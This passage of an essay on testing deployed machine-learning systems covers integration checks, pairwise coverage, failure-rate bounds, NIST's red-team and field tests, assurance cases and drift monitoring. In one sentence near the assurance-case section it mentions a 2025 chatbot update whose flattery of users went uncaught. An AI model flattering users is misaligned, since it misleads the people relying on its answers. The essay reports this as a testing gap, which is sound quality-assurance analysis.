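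Nobody seems to have tested these explanations by changing one cause and measuring the result. A large company could do so quite easily by randomly choosing half of its new projects, putting one person in charge of integration tests in each, and counting the faults that reached users in both halves. If the chosen projects did no better, unclear responsibility would look much less important than the interviews suggest.

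### The case for dividing the work

The imbalance may also be partly sensible. Component tests need few resources, are repeatable, and catch many bad models early. In the steering experiments, failing an open-loop test was nearly always a good reason to improve the network before simulating it further.

Component research can also help more people. If 50 companies use the same model, a researcher who finds a fault in it may save 50 teams from finding it separately, whereas finding a fault in one company's software helps only that company. The company is also better able to test its own system than an outside researcher, because it knows what the system is for, has the equipment and users, and can fix what it finds.

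*Quality Model* classifies only ten of the 80 groups of properties it considers (13%) as belonging strictly to the whole system. Many of the others lead to requirements that a model developer can test.

Machine-learning researchers also have a legitimate interest in comparing learning methods. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data is a natural measure of how well a method generalises. It would also give good guarantees about an application if researchers could establish what data the application will receive. In practice this can be very difficult, and the papers Hutchinson and colleagues read generally didn't attempt it.

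This is a good reason to have more papers on components than on whole systems, so Riccio's count isn't by itself evidence that researchers have the wrong priorities. The same reason also explains why much system testing takes place inside carmakers and hospitals, where academic surveys may miss it.

But this division of labour works only if the owners of systems test them. Many of the product teams in Nahar and Zhou's interviews had no plan for system tests, and health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. The defence that owners ought to run these tests doesn't explain why so many of them don't.

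The ease and usefulness of component tests also don't explain why those tests are so narrow. Practitioners in the *Quality Model* survey mentioned accuracy far more often than response time or resource use, although they rated both among the easiest properties to test. If researchers and developers concentrated on components only because such tests are easy and useful, they should have given speed and memory much more attention.

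Engineers also cannot always separate the machine-learning component cleanly from the rest of the product. In 12 of Nahar and Zhang's 30 products, developers frequently changed machine-learning code and other code together. In Honkling, a program that recognises spoken keywords, the script for training the model directly updates a button on the screen, so changing the button may require changing the script too.

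The defence is weakest for general methods of integration testing. A company can test its own connections, but it has little reason to develop and publish a method that would also suit its competitors. Academics are better placed to do that. A good way to choose test cases for model converters, for example, could help everyone who converts a model, just as a better learning method helps everyone who trains one. The number of people who could benefit is therefore a reason to research integration testing too, yet Riccio's team found only one integration paper among 70.

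## What a systematic approach would need to cover

The cases above point to seven requirements for testing integration and deployment, each corresponding to a failure that component tests missed. Most of the necessary tests already exist, so teams mainly need a way to choose among them, decide how much testing is enough and combine the results.

### Seven requirements

The deployed model should behave like the model the team tested. The mismatched conversions in Jajal's study and Anthropic's faulty search for the most likely token both violated this requirement. Engineers can check for this with differential testing, as long as their test inputs follow the same path through the system as users' requests.

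Each connection between parts should deliver the right information or fail visibly. Gemini CLI failed this requirement when it dropped words from a git message without any visible error. Engineers can test connections by sending known values through them. They can also use *fault injection*, which means breaking something on purpose, such as making a tool time out, to see how the rest of the system reacts. Huo and colleagues write that current agent frameworks rarely support fault injection.

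A system whose outputs affect its later inputs needs closed-loop tests, because small errors can add up, as they did for the steering networks. Agents have the same problem. Huo's team give the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step, and nobody notices the mistake until the agent is stuck in an endless loop.

Staff also have to be able to use the system in their ordinary work. Google's eye-screening model read photographs accurately, but nurses in dark rooms couldn't always take photographs it would accept. Operating conditions matter even when users do everything right. The popsicle-stick inspector's F1 score, for example, fell on site.

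Updates can undo earlier results. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier may release a new model, a developer may edit a prompt, or someone may add documents to the collection that the model searches. Any of these can change the answers while the product's own code stays the same. An update can also introduce new faults while improving the overall score. If it corrects 5% of answers and spoils 3%, accuracy might rise from 90% to 92%, but 30 of every 1,000 cases will have gone from working to failing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that such reversals can damage users' trust.

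Finally, someone has to notice when a working system gets worse and respond. The table gives a suggested test for each requirement. The pass criteria are examples, and a team should set its own before seeing any results.

| Requirement | Suitable test | Pass criterion | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The served model matches the tested model | Send the same inputs to both, using the live route | Differences no larger than those between setups known to be sound | Faults that both versions share |
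| Parts connect correctly | Send known values through each connection, then break it | Every value arrives intact and every break causes a visible error | Problems nobody thought of |
| The system stays safe in a closed loop | Let outputs change later inputs in a simulator or sandbox | No run breaks a safety limit | How often such situations occur, or how realistic the simulator is |
| People can work with it | Watch staff use it for ordinary work | Staff finish on time and catch an agreed share of its errors | Effects that take months to appear |
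| It works in its operating conditions | Shadow run on live inputs, plus planned rare conditions | The upper confidence limit on the error rate is acceptable in each condition | Performance in conditions missing from the sample |
| Updates don't break it | Rerun old cases and compare them one by one, then use a staged release | No new failures in critical cases, and few elsewhere | Harm that appears after the last stage |
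| Monitoring leads to action | Introduce a known fault | A named person gets the alarm and acts within a set time | Whether the alarm would detect other kinds of fault |

### Covering combinations of conditions

Neuron coverage was an attempt to measure test adequacy from the model's internal activations. Another approach is to list the conditions outside the model and count how many combinations of them the tests include.

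Ul Haq and colleagues simulated driving scenes with 32 attributes, which can be combined in more than 2³² ways, or over four billion. At 20 minutes per simulation, running them all would take more than 160,000 years on one computer. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that each value of an attribute appear at least once with each value of every other attribute, and the team achieved it with 90 scenarios.

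A smaller example shows how so few tests can be enough. Suppose the weather is dry or wet, the road is straight or curved, and the car is slow or fast. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

- dry, straight, slow
- dry, curved, fast
- wet, straight, fast
- wet, curved, slow

Each of these tests covers three pairs. A scenario with 32 attributes covers 496 pairs, so the saving grows quickly as engineers add attributes. The method also suits other systems. For example, an agent with ten tools, four kinds of tool error and three permission settings has 120 combinations, but 40 tests can cover every pair.

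The four driving tests would miss a car that leaves the road only when it goes fast around a wet curve, because that fault depends on three values. Covering every set of three would find it, but in this small example that takes all eight possible tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite studies of software in which combinations of six or fewer values triggered most failures. Learned models may not follow this pattern. Ul Haq's team made a sensible compromise by covering pairs of all 32 attributes and then, for two of the three networks, sets of three among the few attributes that seemed to matter most.

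Coverage also depends on someone listing the right attributes. If nobody at Silverline had thought of overhead lamps, a full set of pairs could still have missed the glare. A pair also counts as covered after only one run, as in Bhardwaj's measure of tool coverage.

Pairwise coverage requires only that each pair of conditions appear at least once, so the scenarios don't reflect how often those conditions occur. If the weather can be sunny, rainy or snowy, about a third of the scenarios may have snow, even for a city where it snows on 2% of drives. Suppose a car fails in 30% of snowy scenarios and 2% of the others. If each kind of weather is equally common in the tests, the car would fail about 11% of them, but only about 2.6% of drives in that city. For the same reason, Ul Haq's networks strayed in 83% of closed-loop runs, but that doesn't mean they would stray on 83% of ordinary drives.

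A team needs a planned set of tests to find faults and a random sample of real use to estimate how often they occur. It can also estimate this from the planned tests by weighting their results by how common each condition is in real use, if it knows those frequencies and has enough tests of each condition.

*Set difference combinatorial coverage*, a measure that Chandrasekaran's team describe, could probably help engineers compare their test data with the operating environment. It identifies combinations of values that appear in one dataset but not in another. A factory could compare its test photographs with last month's photographs from the production line and list the combinations of, say, product colour and lighting that it had never tested. The main effort would be recording those attributes for every photograph.

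### What a run of successes can show

A random sample gives a failure rate, but a rate of zero needs careful interpretation. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound is about 0.3%, or one failure in 333 uses. That rate might be acceptable for a program that captions photographs, but it would be far too high for a car's brakes.

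The rule requires a great deal of testing when failures are as rare as fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance.

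Even a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 300 million miles, so its chance of having none is only about 22%. After one crash, the company would need about 474 million miles in total to support the same claim. Collisions and near misses occur far more often, so they are worth studying as well, but the company then has to show that they predict deaths.

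Three things commonly make the rule's bound too low:

- *Changed software.* The bound applies to one version. If the company releases an update every month, each version drives about four million miles. A month without a fatal crash then shows only that the rate is below about 72 per 100 million miles. Much of the older evidence may still be relevant, but the company has to argue for that, because the formula can't establish it.
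- *Dependent trials.* Suppose 1,000 photographs show only ten different parts, with 100 photographs of each. If the model always gives the same result for the same part, there are really ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. Weaker dependence also matters. With a correlation of 0.1 between photographs of the same part, a standard rough correction leaves the equivalent of about 92 trials and a bound of about 3%.
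- *Shifting conditions.* If all 1,000 trials took place by day but 20% of use is at night, the failure rate at night could be anything. The trials then support an overall bound of about 20%, not 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound in the first example doubles to 0.6%.

### Field tests and combined scores

Different kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about the same system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested chatbot applications in three ways in a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it as they might in everyday life, for example to plan a trip.

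NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Five of the questions its annotators answered appear in all three kinds of test, so they allow a fair comparison. Averaged over those questions, a travel planner scored 0.7 in model testing and 2.1 in field testing, while a meal planner scored 6.3 in model testing and 2.8 in field testing. If field testing is the better guide to ordinary use, the fixed prompts in model testing understated the travel planner's risk and overstated the meal planner's.

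These differences are only suggestive, because the travel planner had five fixed prompts and the meal planner had eight. The meal prompts included some odd requests, such as hamburgers "the more raw, the better". The field test also differed somewhat from normal use, since NIST assigned the tasks. People might check a travel plan more carefully if they were spending their own money on it.

In NIST's published examples, the overall score is the highest of the three test scores. This rule is cautious, but it meant that eight prompts determined the meal planner's overall score of 6.3, although both tests with people produced scores about half as high.

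More recent guidance gives organisations more freedom. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. In September, NIST added a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. This flexibility makes sense because AI systems differ so much, but each organisation still has to decide what overall conclusion its results support.

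### Joining the evidence in one argument

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims, then gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Zhou describes one method for machine-learning components, AMLAS, which covers hazard analysis, data management, and evidence that the component works under relevant operating conditions.

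Suppose a factory claims that its inspection system catches at least 90% of scratched products. It might support this with three results from different stages (the figures are invented):

- An integration test with deliberately scratched products shows that the camera photographs 98% of the scratches.
- A test under the factory's lights shows that the model flags 95% of the scratches in those photographs.
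- Observation during ordinary shifts shows that operators act on 97% of the correct flags.

Multiplying these gives 90.3%, so the claim only just holds, even though the model's own figure is 95%. The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is measured on scratches that got through the previous step. The percentages are also estimates, and if each were one percentage point lower, the system would catch only 87.5%. The factory should therefore collect more evidence or make a weaker claim.

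The structure also helps after an update. If the factory replaces the camera's lens, it needs new evidence for the first two figures but can probably keep the third. This is more reasonable than repeating every test or assuming that all the old results still apply.

The approach fits how carmakers already work. Song and colleagues found that simulators, test tracks and public roads supply different kinds of evidence and can't simply replace one another. One interviewee said his company plans tests around the objectives it has to demonstrate, such as safety, and the evidence each objective needs.

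The biggest weakness of an assurance case is that its author usually wants the system approved, and so may choose favourable evidence or leave out an awkward claim. A case for OpenAI's April 2025 update could have looked strong, with good benchmark scores and a successful user trial, without mentioning flattery. Someone independent should therefore look for ways the main claim could be false even if all the listed evidence is true.

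### Monitoring when right answers arrive late

An assurance case also needs evidence that its assumptions remain true after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to identify what makes monitoring difficult. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still does its job, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people.

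The publication collects problems and open questions but doesn't give teams a procedure to follow. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and some didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. They also had no settled answer about how often to check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

A basic difficulty is that the right answers may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never arrive. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis. A factory might not learn of a missed scratch until a customer complains months later, and a chatbot's developer may never find out whether its advice was good.

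Without right answers, engineers can still detect changes in the inputs. One of the measures in Ahmed's testing framework is the *population stability index* (PSI). It sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's current share, aᵢ, with its earlier share, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Suppose 20% of a factory's photographs used to be dark, 60% medium and 20% bright, and the shares are now 40%, 50% and 10%. The population stability index is about 0.23. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as a small change and values above 0.25 as a large one, so this would be a moderate change.

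A high index doesn't mean the model has become less accurate, because the model may handle dark photographs well. Accuracy can also fall while the index stays at zero. If the factory adopts a stricter standard for scratches, the photographs look the same but some of the right answers change. This is *concept drift*, and Ahmed notes that detecting it requires knowing the right answers.

Ahmed's framework checks each feature of the inputs separately, so it can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of a factory's hoods are white and half are black, and the white ones are photographed at a dimly lit station and the black ones at a brightly lit one. If the factory swaps the two, half the hoods are still white and half the photographs are still taken in bright light, so neither check would detect that every white hood is now photographed in bright light.

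Checking many features also makes false alarms more likely, as running many agent scenarios does. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that drift detectors often raise too many false alarms, and that designing them to react quickly may make this worse. With very large samples, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant, so the alarm should also depend on the size of the change.

Labelling a small random sample is usually a better check. Suppose a model is normally right on 95% of photographs, and a worker labels 100 random ones each week. If ten or more errors trigger an alarm, false alarms will occur in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If accuracy falls to 90%, the chance of an alarm is about 55% in the first week and 80% within two weeks. At a minute per photograph, the labelling takes less than two hours a week.

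The same calculation can help a team decide how often to check. If the line makes 1,000 parts a day, five days a week, the fall to 90% would cause about 450 extra errors on average before the weekly check raised an alarm. Labelling 100 photographs every day would reduce this to about 90, but it would take five times as much work and cause about seven false alarms a year. The better choice depends on how much harm each error does.

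The sample has to include parts that the model passed, because checking only flagged parts can't reveal missed defects. If defects are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them, so the factory can send some parts with known scratches down the line on each shift. This tests the camera, lights, model and screen together, and the right answers are available immediately, but it won't reveal a new kind of defect.

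If correct answers arrive a month late, an alarm that depends on them will be late too. In the meantime, engineers can watch how many photographs the model rejects or how often operators overrule it. A change in either is a good reason to label more photographs, but it isn't proof of a fault. User surveys are probably less reliable. A participant in a NIST workshop said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

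### From an alarm to an action

Rao and colleagues describe calls for "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or correction. A useful threshold also specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. For example, if the system misclassifies ten of the week's 100 labelled photographs, the shift manager might have to restore full manual inspection within an hour. Without such a rule, a busy manager can easily decide to wait another week.

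The immediate action should usually limit the harm while engineers look for the cause. Ahmed's framework can also start retraining automatically, which is riskier. If a dirty lens caused accuracy to fall, the factory should clean it rather than retrain the model on photographs taken through it. Chandrasekaran's team add that engineers should keep their test data up to date. Otherwise they may approve the new version of the model for conditions that no longer exist.

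To find the cause, engineers need to know what changed. Each record should include the versions of the model, the prompt and the serving software, and the route the request took. Such records could have helped Anthropic connect the jump in complaints with that day's change in server load. Participants in the NIST workshops said that logging was difficult when a system ran on many machines and that detailed logs could threaten users' privacy. Recording versions and routes raises fewer privacy concerns than storing whole conversations, so it is a reasonable place to start.

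### Which tests a small team should run first

A small team can't do all of this before its first release. Rao's participants described the costs of comprehensive monitoring as significant, especially when people have to review the results. One of the engineers whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that fitting a vehicle with cameras, signal recorders and other equipment before a physical test can take considerable work.

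A team can set priorities by estimating how much time each test would save per hour of work. A four-hour test with a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise take 100 hours to deal with saves an average of five hours for each hour spent. An 80-hour test with a 50% chance of finding a 400-hour fault saves 2.5. Both are worth running, but the short one should come first. The team will have to guess these figures, since researchers have published little about how often each kind of test finds a serious fault. Even rough guesses should help it avoid spending all its testing time on the model.

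For most small teams, this order seems sensible:

1. *Run the existing test set through the finished product.* The team already has the right answers, and this can reveal faults in conversion, input preparation and serving.
2. *Test each connection with a few known values.* Start with connections where a failure would be silent or irreversible, such as the code that deletes files.
3. *Watch real users for a day or two.* This is a cheap way to find bad lighting, slow networks and confusing screens.
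4. *Prepare to detect and undo a bad release.* The team needs a weekly labelled sample, a trigger for action and a rollback that it has actually tried.
5. *Release in stages, or begin with a shadow run.* These take the longest, so they come last.

The cheap tests come first partly because the faults they catch would make later results unreliable. A month-long shadow run is mostly wasted if the software has been preparing every photograph incorrectly. A team whose system controls a vehicle or acts on live data should also run closed-loop tests before the staged release, even if those tests use most of the budget.

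A team can usually postpone a full plan of pairwise tests until it knows which conditions matter. It can also postpone precise estimates of very low failure rates, unless the system could seriously hurt someone. Measuring neuron coverage is probably not worth the effort at all for a small team.

Restricting the system often takes less work than testing everything it could do. A factory could use its inspector only for black hoods until it has tested the inspector on white ones, and an agent's developers could require approval before it deletes anything. If a failure could kill someone and the team can't gather enough evidence to rule that out, it should have a qualified person check every output, or not release the system.
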